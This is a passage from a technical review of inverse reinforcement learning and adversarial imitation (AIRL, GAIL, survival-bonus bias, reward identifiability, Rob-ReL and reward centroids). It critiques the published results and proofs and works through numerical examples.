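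Still, 130.3 is only about 41% of the score from training on the true reward. With the transferred GAIL policy's score as the baseline instead of zero, the learned reward achieves about half of the possible improvement. If the learned reward had equalled the true one up to a constant, as the theorem guarantees in the ideal case, the remaining gap would have to come from the policy training. Fu and colleagues do not separate this cause from error in the learned reward. They give means without a spread, and they do not report how long the ant's episodes lasted or whether a fall could end them. If a fall did end them, the undetermined constant in g would have affected the ant's behaviour.

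Two training details probably helped. In the continuous-control experiments, g was a linear function of the state, while h was a small neural network. A linear reward can favour forward speed if speed is one of the state's coordinates, but it can hardly describe particular postures. This restriction is much tighter than requiring the reward to depend only on the state, and it is not part of the theorems. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds. They explain that without these samples, the reward "forgets" what earlier policies learned from it and fits only the latest policy's mistakes, which makes it hard to train a new agent from scratch.

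The restriction had a price in ordinary imitation. With 50 demonstrations on each of four tasks, action-dependent AIRL did about as well as GAIL.

| Task | AIRL, action-dependent | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

State-only AIRL lost little on Swimmer but more than half its score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. The paper does not explain why. Arnob describes a trade-off in these experiments: the version that imitated best failed to retrain a policy after the change, and the version that transferred imitated less well.

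### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce AIRL's performance. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) proposed *f-IRL*, which learns a state-only reward directly by matching how often the expert visits each state, and so needs no shaping network. For comparison, they re-implemented AIRL using the reinforcement learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Fu and colleagues had used. Even after heavy tuning, their version of AIRL reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and about 1% or less on Hopper, Walker and Ant.

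On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report scores of 141.1 for their own method and 145.5 for an older maximum-entropy method, both restricted to state-only rewards. Their table also lists the scores that Fu and colleagues published for AIRL (130.3) and the true reward (315.5). Ni and colleagues could not match AIRL's published performance, so their table does not independently confirm it. Their own results do suggest that other state-only methods can get an ant to crawl with two legs disabled. Both methods score about 45% of the published true-reward score, but the comparison is rough because that score came from TRPO and theirs from SAC.

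Arnob reports better results with the same algorithm. With SAC training the policy, AIRL imitated best when its discriminator used a state-only reward, so the same configuration could be used for both imitation and transfer. Arnob also claims to have retrained a policy on the learned reward after a significant change to the task.

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL by dividing the policy into several sub-policies, or options, each with its own reward, and uses ordinary AIRL as a baseline. Its transfer tests moved the trained policy to a new body without further training. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, against 335.4 for training on the true reward. On an ant with all legs doubled in length, it scored −11.6 against 142.9. These scores measure how well an old gait suits a new body, and a bad reward could have produced the same gait. Yet 134.3 is 40% of the true-reward score, nearly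 the same share as in Fu and colleagues' experiment, so reaching that share does not by itself show that a reward transferred. Fu and colleagues' result is more convincing because the transferred GAIL policy failed on the same disabled ant.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from Arctic ship routes, froze them, and used them to train new agents to reach goals left out of the training data. The standard form of AIRL, with its state-only g, transferred best, at 0.809. Agents trained on a nonlinear AIRL reward reached the goals in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for a random policy, but the same reward produced complete routes 12 to 14 times the correct length. The study attributes reliable transfer mainly to the form of the reward and the stability of the optimization, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' emphasis on form. However, it tested transfer only to new destinations,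 not to new dynamics.

### The dispute over the rank condition

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against reports of poor transfer. They consider the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a replacement that they expect large environments to meet almost automatically. If large environments do meet it, the poor transfer must have another cause, and they attribute it to the algorithm that trains the policy.

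Their condition uses P, the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. It requires the rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to be one less than the number of states. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Because each row of P sums to one, P − I always has at least one redundant row, and the condition allows no more than one.

The proof begins with the equation for e(s) given above and averages it over the expert's actions. In matrix form,

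(γP − I)Φ = e

Zhang and colleagues then set the right side to zero and let γ approach 1. Under the rank condition, only constant functions Φ solve the resulting equation. They conclude that Φ is constant, and hence that e is constant and the learned reward is correct up to a constant.

The conclusion does not follow, because e is the unknown error in the reward and setting it to zero assumes what the proof should show. When γ = 1, the rank condition fixes Φ up to a constant for any given e that admits a solution, but it does not force e to be constant. When γ < 1, the averaged equation constrains e even less, because γP − I is invertible and every e has exactly one matching Φ. Fu and colleagues' proof worked because the equation had to hold for each action separately, and averaging over the actions removes that requirement.

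The rank condition is not enough in a ring of rooms where every action moves the agent one room clockwise. P − I has the required rank for any number of rooms, but the agent has no real choice, so the expert behaves the same way under every reward and the observer learns nothing about which rooms it values. If a new door then gives the agent a choice, a reward learned from this behaviour may send it anywhere. The proof of Theorem 5.1 suggests a sounder condition that also covers random outcomes. It requires that if, in every state, all actions give a function Φ the same average next value, then Φ is constant.

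Zhang and colleagues then show that large random tables meet their rank condition with high probability. They draw each row of P at random, with no state favoured in advance, and prove that one singular value of P − I is zero while the rest approach 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave consistent results. Even if the mathematics is right, it may have little bearing on transfer because the first theorem is flawed. The random tables are also unlike most physical environments because they let the agent jump from any state to almost any other in one step, whereas a robot can only move to a nearby posture. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to a limited number of obstacles, but in their maze simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider. They leave this limit to future work.

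Zhang and colleagues' explanation in terms of training does not depend on the rank condition. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from the current policy's behaviour. An off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, also reuses behaviour from older policies. They argue that this reuse makes the updates noisier and degrades the reward while AIRL is learning it. Once the reward is frozen, reuse helps because the agent needs less practice in the new environment. They therefore learn the reward with PPO and train the new agent with SAC.

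The mathematical argument for this is loose. It attributes the extra noise to a correction factor, the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's, but the update rule that Arnob writes out for SAC contains no such ratio. The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and training the new agent. They tested each on three pairs of mazes, on the disabled ant, and on an ant with legs twice as long, with five random seeds each. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five cases. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new agent.

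This pattern fits the trouble Ni and colleagues had with AIRL after replacing TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, with SAC. Arnob's favourable report on SAC does not fit it, although Zhang and colleagues list that study among those in which AIRL transferred poorly. Their own comparison is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters on these tasks. It is less clear whether the state-only term g explains the new agent's results, because the published pseudocode trains the agent on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which includes the shaping term h, and not on g alone.

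## The case that good imitation can come from a survival bonus

An imitation algorithm can produce a high score by rewarding the agent for keeping the episode going, even if its reward captures little about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues raised this objection to GAIL in 2018. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it acts as a survival bonus if the absorbing state gives zero reward. An agent that only tries to stay upright has to learn to balance, and balancing often increases the true reward too, so the score rises whether or not the agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

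The objection depends on the constant that the theory in the last two sections left undetermined. If the agent can end the episode, this constant can determine the agent's behavior.

### A constant that changes behaviour

In an endless task, adding the same number c to the reward of every step raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), so the agent's choices stay the same. This is a special case of potential shaping. With Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, the shaping term is

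γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ) = c

Now let the episode end after T steps, with an absorbing state that pays zero. The agent then collects c only T times, and the extra return is

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This amount grows with T, and T depends on what the agent does. If c = 0.693, which is GAIL's reward when D is one half, and γ = 0.99, an episode of 50 steps yields about 27 and one of 1,000 steps yields about 69. A robot that falls after 50 steps therefore misses out on about 42. Because of discounting, most of the 69 comes from the first few hundred steps, but the incentive doesn't weaken later, since at any moment in the episode, staying up for another 100 steps is worth about 44. If c is −0.693, these amounts become negative and the robot gains by falling early.

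The shaping theorem does not cover this case, because it requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere else, the shaping term for the last step is 0 + c/(1 − γ), or 69.3 in the example, whereas the added constant is only 0.693. So adding a constant would be harmless if the last step instead added the constant's discounted sum over an endless episode. An absorbing state with zero reward leaves out the rest of that sum. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, discussed in a later section, is to learn a reward for the absorbing state.

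### Three rewards from one discriminator

Programmers commonly use one of three formulas to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three increase with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. If all episodes have the same length, the choice between them is fairly technical. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that each formula makes the policy minimize a different measure of distance from the expert's behaviour. With log D − log(1 − D), for example, the policy minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence, and is penalized heavily for doing things the expert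 never does.

If episodes can end early, the sign of the reward also matters. The positive reward −log(1 − D) suits a walking robot, but not a robot that should finish a job quickly. The reward log D suits the quick job because it penalizes every step, but it cannot provide a survival bonus, and Kostrikov and colleagues warn that it makes agents collapse in tasks that need one.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign and is zero when the discriminator cannot tell the policy from the expert, but it is still biased at the start of training. An untrained walker moves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator soon assigns a low D to almost everything it does. With D at 0.1, each step has a reward of −2.20. The discounted return is then about −21 if the walker falls after 10 steps and about −139 if it stays up for 100, so it does best to fall at once. It then misses the later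 parts of the gait, where it might have found steps with a positive reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly end their episodes early to avoid further penalties.

Researchers still propose rewards with a fixed sign. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a reward that always lies between 0 and 1, and presents this positivity as an advantage. In a task that ends when the robot falls, such a reward includes a survival bonus unless the algorithm handles the end of an episode separately.

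### A detour that pays better than the goal

A survival bonus can lead an agent away from the expert's behaviour even if the discriminator works perfectly. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a three-state example. The agent starts in state 1 and can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, where the episode ends. The expert's path is 1, 2, goal. An imitator goes back once, so its path is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

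The best possible discriminator compares how large a share each move has in the two sets of data.

| Move | Share in expert's data | Share in imitator's data | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The detour earns 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 = 2.44. The move back earns nothing, but it lets the agent repeat the first move and collect its 0.693 again. The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base scales every reward by the same factor, so the detour still earns more.

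Under these rewards, the direct path is better only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.73. Practitioners are unlikely to choose a value that low, because Orsini and colleagues found that values from 0.97 to 0.99 performed well on all their tasks.

The problem remains even if the imitator drops the detour and copies the expert exactly. D is then one half for both of the expert's moves, and the direct path earns 1.38. If the move back still earns nothing, the detour earns 2.05, so a perfect imitator would get more reward by returning to the detour than by continuing to copy the expert.

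Ho and Ermon's result that GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure is consistent with this, because it concerns an endless task, where the discounted visits of every policy add up to the same total, 1/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, a policy can increase its total by staying in them longer. The discriminator does not detect this increase, because it trains on equal numbers of transitions from the expert and the policy and compares only their relative frequencies.

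*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extended the argument to expert paths of any length. In its example, a discriminator gives a reward R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. The agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one for as long as it can. It gives up R on the first wrong action, but receives R one step later and at every second step after that, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times R. The agent gains from this whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the later rewards are worth nearly 50 times R.

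Kostrikov and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations by steering the arm in virtual reality. The agent failed completely when trained on −log(1 − D) without special treatment of endings. The bias produces a low score on this task, which an experimenter will notice, but it can raise the score on a walking task.

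### A hopper trained without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do with the bias alone, without any expert demonstrations. Their task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. They used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received a reward of 0.693 at each step whatever it did. The agent reached scores of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than a policy trained by behavioural cloning on real (though thinned-out) demonstrations.

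Hopper's true reward changes how we should interpret the score. According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a documentation page for the simulator, the robot receives 1 for every step in which it stays healthy, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for using its motors. It is healthy as long as its torso stays high and upright enough. The episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy or after 1,000 steps. The older documentation for Gym, the software in which many of these tasks first appeared, lists the same bonus of 1 per step.

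A hopper that stands still for the whole episode therefore scores almost exactly 1,000. So does one that moves forwards at an average of one metre per second and falls after 500 steps, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. If the agent stood still, it earned the full survival bonus and nothing for moving forwards. An expert that stays up throughout and scores about 3,000 earns the other 2,000 by moving forwards at about two metres per second.

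This makes the experiment stronger evidence against using the score as a measure, since an agent can earn a third of the expert's score without attempting the task. It also weakens Kostrikov and colleagues' conclusion that the form of the reward may already help the algorithm move towards the expert's policy. Balancing is part of hopping, but a policy that has learned only to balance may still have to learn most of the gait.

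In even simpler tasks, a constant reward may be enough for a perfect score. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for algorithms of this kind, an agent can solve two popular tasks by learning one bit, the sign of the reward. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole balanced on a cart falls, so an agent given any constant positive reward learns to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent given a constant penalty learns to get there.

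The untrained discriminator in the Hopper experiment gives the same output as GAIL's discriminator at the end of an ideal run, when the policy matches the expert. Freezing the reward at that point and training a new hopper on it would repeat Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment, so the new hopper should score near 1,000. The policy from the ideal run would score about 3,000.

The run's own policy scored the extra 2,000 because of the rewards it received earlier in training. A good score can therefore be evidence that the demonstrations shaped the policy, even if nothing more can be learned from the final reward. A real discriminator never quite reaches the ideal, and its final version may still penalize movements that neither the expert nor the finished policy makes. The retraining tests in a later section address how useful these remaining penalties are.

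### How often the bias decides the result

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation algorithms, turns the three-state example into two tests with the same states and moves. The agent can go back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns a true reward of +1 in one test, so the expert stays, and −1 in the other, so the expert leaves as soon as it can.

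Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tests, each with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than a random policy when leaving was right, so the first test alone would not have revealed their failure. The third matched the expert only when leaving was right. A shortage of data cannot explain these results, because each algorithm received 500,000 steps of expert demonstration, as many as it had steps of training. The agents that stayed too long were trained on demonstrations in which the expert left at once in every episode.

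Tasks this small may exaggerate the problem, since the agent has little to decide except when to leave. Orsini and colleagues studied larger ones, training more than 500,000 agents on simulated robots and hands with dozens of design options set at random, then comparing the results for each option. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops what it is holding, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. On those tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when the absorbing state had no learned reward, but the advantage disappeared when it had one. Orsini and colleagues infer that, without a learned reward for the absorbing state, much of the learning comes from the bias toward longer episodes rather than from imitating the expert.

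Their measure averages each agent's score over the whole of training, so an agent that learned to balance sooner would score higher even if its final performance were no better than the others'. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how agents learn than of how well they perform once trained.

The same study also contains a result that a survival bonus cannot explain. On two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, so the agent cannot change how often it collects a constant reward. Yet −log(1 − D) gave the best results there too. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this reward's distance measure penalizes the agent less when it cannot copy a human exactly, because the penalty for missing any one state stays finite.

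Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, were more sceptical of the survival bias. They compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, with five expert demonstrations per task, and trained the policy with PPO. The table gives normalized scores for five of the formulas, where values near 1 mean successful imitation.

| Task | Can a fall end it? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | D | exp(D) |
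|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.11 | −0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Since −log(1 − D) worked in every task and log D often failed, Wang and Li suggest that the survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine, and that the bias towards ending episodes is the more common problem. That conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. In the four tasks where a fall can end the episode, the expert stays up, so a survival bonus helps the agent and is unlikely to do visible harm. None of the six tasks resembles the one in which a robot arm had to finish quickly.

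Row by row, the results fit Kostrikov and colleagues' account well. Where a fall cannot end the episode, all the formulas score about the same. Where it can, log D always fails and log D − log(1 − D) fails in three of four cases, as one would expect if the agents learn early on to fall. The training algorithm also matters. When Wang and Li replaced PPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, log D − log(1 − D) succeeded on BipedalWalker, but log D still failed.

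The last two columns, which compare the rewards D and exp(D), come close to testing the effect of the constant directly. For D between 0 and 1, exp(D) is roughly 1 + 1.72 × D, so apart from scale and a slight curve, it is D with a constant added. Adding the constant makes no difference on HalfCheetah and Reacher, as expected from the shaping argument, but it lowers the score on the other four tasks. On Ant, the score falls from 1.11 to −0.01.

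An extra survival bonus therefore hurt learning even on tasks where survival is good. With the reward D, an agent that balances clumsily receives almost nothing per step and has to move more like the expert to receive more. With exp(D), it receives at least 1 per step, out of a possible 2.72, however it balances. Wang and Li similarly suspect that this guaranteed reward damages early learning. Their results are evidence against the strongest interpretation of the Hopper experiment, that any positive reward is enough. A positive sign helped on these tasks, but the agents also needed a reward that clearly separated expert-like steps from others.

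### Scores that a constant reward can match

To measure how much the bias contributes on a task, one can train another agent on a constant reward and compare the scores. Jena and colleagues did this on five small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal or open a door. They set the constant to log 0.5, or −0.693 per step, the value of log D for an untrained discriminator. The table shows how often the trained agents completed the task, over 20 episodes for each of three random seeds.

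| Task | What ends the episode | Constant −0.693 | log D, trained | log D − log(1 − D), trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

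The trained reward's perfect score in the empty room does not show that the reward contains any information about the task. The goal is the only way to end the episode early, so an agent trained only to avoid further penalties will learn to reach it. A constant reward of +0.693 produced no successes on any of the five tasks, and −log(1 − D) with a trained discriminator succeeded 3% of the time in the empty room and never elsewhere. Agents trained with these two rewards stayed in the grid until time ran out.

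When a task can end in several ways, an agent cannot learn from a constant penalty which ending is correct. In GoToDoor, the agent should open the red door, but opening any door ends the episode. Jena and colleagues explain that the agent with the constant penalty goes to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (Their text gives its success rate as 25%, their table as 38%.) In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one. With the constant penalty it never succeeded, presumably because it went straight for the blue door. With the trained reward log D, it succeeded in 83% of episodes.

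In the informal blog post *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) describes a similar comparison on mazes that the agent sees as images. She removed the expert's data from the discriminator's training and kept log D as the reward. The agent quickly learned to reach the exit in several mazes where a version of GAIL with demonstrations failed. In a maze that also contained lava, it learned nothing useful, because an incentive to leave doesn't distinguish the exit from the lava.

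But when Dsouza tried truly constant rewards, the agents did not learn. She suggests that learning from images was difficult or that she had not tuned enough. Another reason may be that the discriminator in her successful runs kept training on the agent's own data. It would then have lowered D most for the places the agent visited most often, so unfamiliar places would have been penalized less, which encourages exploration. If so, her successful agents had more help than a constant reward gives, and the maze results overstate what the sign of the reward can do alone.

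Kostrikov and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where a constant reward does about as well as the learned one, as in Jena and colleagues' empty room, and much weaker where the constant fails. A constant reward cannot represent the order in which to open two doors, so the agents that opened them correctly must have learned the order from the demonstrations, through the discriminator's rewards during training.

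## The case that the exact reward need not be known

An observer who cannot identify the expert's reward may still know enough for her purpose if every reward that fits the demonstrations would lead to the same result in use. Skalse and Abate point out that what IRL has to deliver depends on why someone uses it. For imitation, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted as long as it helps the training, but it has to match as closely as possible when the goal is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a criterion that applies to any data source and any use.

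### When ambiguity is harmless

The criterion sorts the possible rewards into groups in two ways. In the first sorting, two rewards share a group if they would produce exactly the same data, so that no amount of data can tell them apart. In the second, they share a group if they would give the same output in the intended use, for example the same optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every group from the first sorting lies inside a group from the second. If f(R) is the data that a reward R produces and g(R) is the output wanted from it, the condition is that for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

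f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose a person takes one of three drinks, and only four rewards are possible.

| Reward | Tea | Coffee | Water | Drink she takes | Best drink without tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| R₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 | Tea | Water |
| R₃ | 2 | 3 | 1 | Coffee | Coffee |
| R₄ | 1 | 3 | 2 | Coffee | Coffee |

Her choice separates R₁ and R₂ from R₃ and R₄. That is all a robot needs to know to fetch her favourite of the same three drinks. But if the tea has run out, the best remaining drink differs under R₁ and R₂, and an observer who saw her take tea cannot tell the robot which to bring. If she had taken coffee, the observer would know enough, because coffee is the best remaining drink under both R₃ and R₄. One can check the criterion before collecting data, but it has to hold for every possible true reward, so a use can fail it even when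 the data that arrive would have been sufficient.

Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. These include demonstrations from an optimal or entropy-regularized expert, and a person's judgements about which of two recorded behaviours is better, if she errs more often when the two are close in value. Error-free judgements can be insufficient, because they reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. Suppose tea is worth 3, water is worth 1, and coffee is worth either 2.9 or 1.1. The ranking of the drinks is the same either way. But if a robot must choose between coffee and a machine that dispenses tea or water with equal probability, which is worth 2 on average, it should choose coffee if coffee is worth 2.9 and the machine if coffee is worth 1.1.

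Even where the criterion holds, it makes the ambiguity harmless only for an agent that finds the optimal policy. The best drink is the same under R₃ and R₄, but if a badly trained robot brings something else, tea is better than water under R₃ and worse under R₄. Because practical algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

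### What changes with new dynamics

The missing tea is a simple example of a changed environment. Skalse and colleagues' theorem from an earlier section shows more generally that a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly under the old dynamics can take almost any average values wherever the dynamics have changed. Rewards that the data cannot distinguish then lead to different policies, so the criterion fails.

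More detailed knowledge of the expert in the old environment may not help. Skalse and colleagues proved that even exact Q values do not determine how an action's reward is divided among the states it may lead to. Anything calculated from the expert's Q values, including her policy, leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the Q values do. So even an observer who could read the Q values would have no guarantee under new dynamics either.

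However, if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, exact Q values determine it completely, though the policy alone still does not. That ambiguity was enough to cause the failure in the earlier example where two actions swapped their effects.

### From a yes-or-no criterion to a loss

The criterion treats a trivial disagreement between two rewards the same as a disastrous one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure the disagreement. They define L(r, x) as the loss from deploying x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the highest return achievable there under r, minus the return of x.

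They keep the whole feasible set and choose the x whose largest loss over that set is smallest:

x = arg min over x′ of [max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x′)]

Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains in the worst case the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If a user can tolerate a loss of that size, she can deploy x without knowing the true reward. Otherwise she has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that these methods make this choice without a clear justification and without estimating the damage it could do.

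Lazzati and Metelli's comparison with Skalse and colleagues' criterion uses two candidate rewards for three actions. The first gives 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs between them, so the ambiguity is harmful under the criterion. Yet if Δ is 0.1, an agent that always takes the first action loses at most 0.1 under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better still. That mixture would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ), or about 0.91, and loses at most about 0.091.

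Some older imitation algorithms make a worst-case choice of this kind. Abbeel and Ng's method searches for a policy whose return is close to the expert's under every reward in a family. An agent that copies the expert exactly has no loss under any of these rewards, so their guarantee did not require knowing the true one. If the dynamics change, exact copying may be impossible, and the worst-case loss can then be large.

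The earlier example with swapped actions shows how large. Originally, action a led to the goal, action b led to another state, and the expert's behaviour revealed that a was better by 0.9. Let d be how much more the goal is worth than the other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal accounts for 0.9d of a's advantage, so the remaining 0.9(1 − d) must be an immediate reward for taking a. After the swap, a's advantage over b is

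0.9(1 − d) − 0.9d = 0.9(1 − 2d)

The true reward had d = 1, so b is now better by 0.9. The misleading alternative had d = 0, so a still appears better by 0.9. If the observer knows only that d lies between 0 and 1, always taking the same action could lose 0.9 in reward. Tossing a coin to choose between a and b gives the smallest worst-case expected loss, 0.45, but ignores everything the expert did.

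A larger feasible set makes the guarantee weaker. If d can be anything from −10 to 10, even the best policy could lose about 9, and if d has no limits, every policy could lose an unlimited amount. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a similar example and conclude that a worst-case method needs a bound on the rewards, such as −1 to 1, though they concede that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. They also say the worst-case approach may be too conservative and that finding the policy it selects is computationally hard in general.

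### What Rob-ReL computes

Rob-ReL, the algorithm in the robustness paper, avoids this computational problem by answering a narrower question. Given two policies, it estimates how much more return the first earns than the second under a person's unknown reward. Its output is a number, not a policy for a new environment. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state at each time step. The difference in return is then a sum, over all these cases, of the difference in frequency times the reward.
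2. Turn the data into constraints on the reward, which must lie between 0 and 1 everywhere. A demonstration requires that the demonstrator's return be within some tolerance t of the best possible. A comparison requires that one recorded behaviour, or one policy, earn at least as much as another.
3. Search the rewards that satisfy all the constraints for the largest difference in return, M, and the smallest, m.
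4. Report the midpoint (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as its largest possible error.

The search in step 3 is a convex problem, so it has no false optima in which the algorithm could get stuck. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by no more than a chosen amount ε. The reported error bound is also accurate to within ε. The number of recorded episodes needed for each policy grows no faster than

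SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)

apart from constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Learning the dynamics of an environment in which someone gave a demonstration can take up to about S times as many.

The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with a safety margin of ξ. No reward can do so if the demonstrator has to be exactly optimal, because her return would have to exceed the best possible return. The theorem therefore does not cover the classic assumption of a perfect expert, and the user has to allow demonstrators a tolerance of at least ξ.

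Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a simulated three-lane road, where an agent meets balls, squares and triangles over five steps. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL estimated how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could have been off by up to 1.64.

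The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers. An arbitrary reward would have given a definite answer with no sign of this uncertainty. The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so it didn't test how much data the method needs. With 12 states, three actions, five steps, and ε and ξ both set to 0.1, the expression above exceeds a billion episodes. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one grows with H⁵, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32.

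### An average member of the feasible set

The centroid paper replaces the worst case with an average. The observer gives each reward in the feasible set a weight and chooses the policy with the smallest average loss. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return under many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The observer can therefore compute the average reward, or centroid, and train an agent on it in the usual way.

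For an entropy-regularized expert, every reward in the feasible set is λ log π(a|s) plus shaping terms built from a free function v. Lazzati and Metelli give equal weight to all functions v with values between −C and C, for some constant C. Each v has the same weight as −v, so the shaping terms cancel in the average, or centroid, and leave λ log π(a|s). For an optimal expert, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for any other action there. Both centroids can be estimated from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics.

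The first of these is the short-sighted reward that Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid. In the example with swapped actions, an agent trained on it never reaches the goal. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the problem but reply that Fu and colleagues needed further assumptions to get a more transferable reward, whereas the centroid minimizes the average error when no such assumptions are available.

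Their reply is right for the weights they chose, but other weights would give other policies from the same demonstrations. If the observer weights all values of d from −C to C equally, the average d is 0 and the agent should take a. If she allows only values from 0 to 1, the average is 1/2 and the two actions are equally good. If she allows only rewards that depend on the state, d has to be 1 and the agent should take b.

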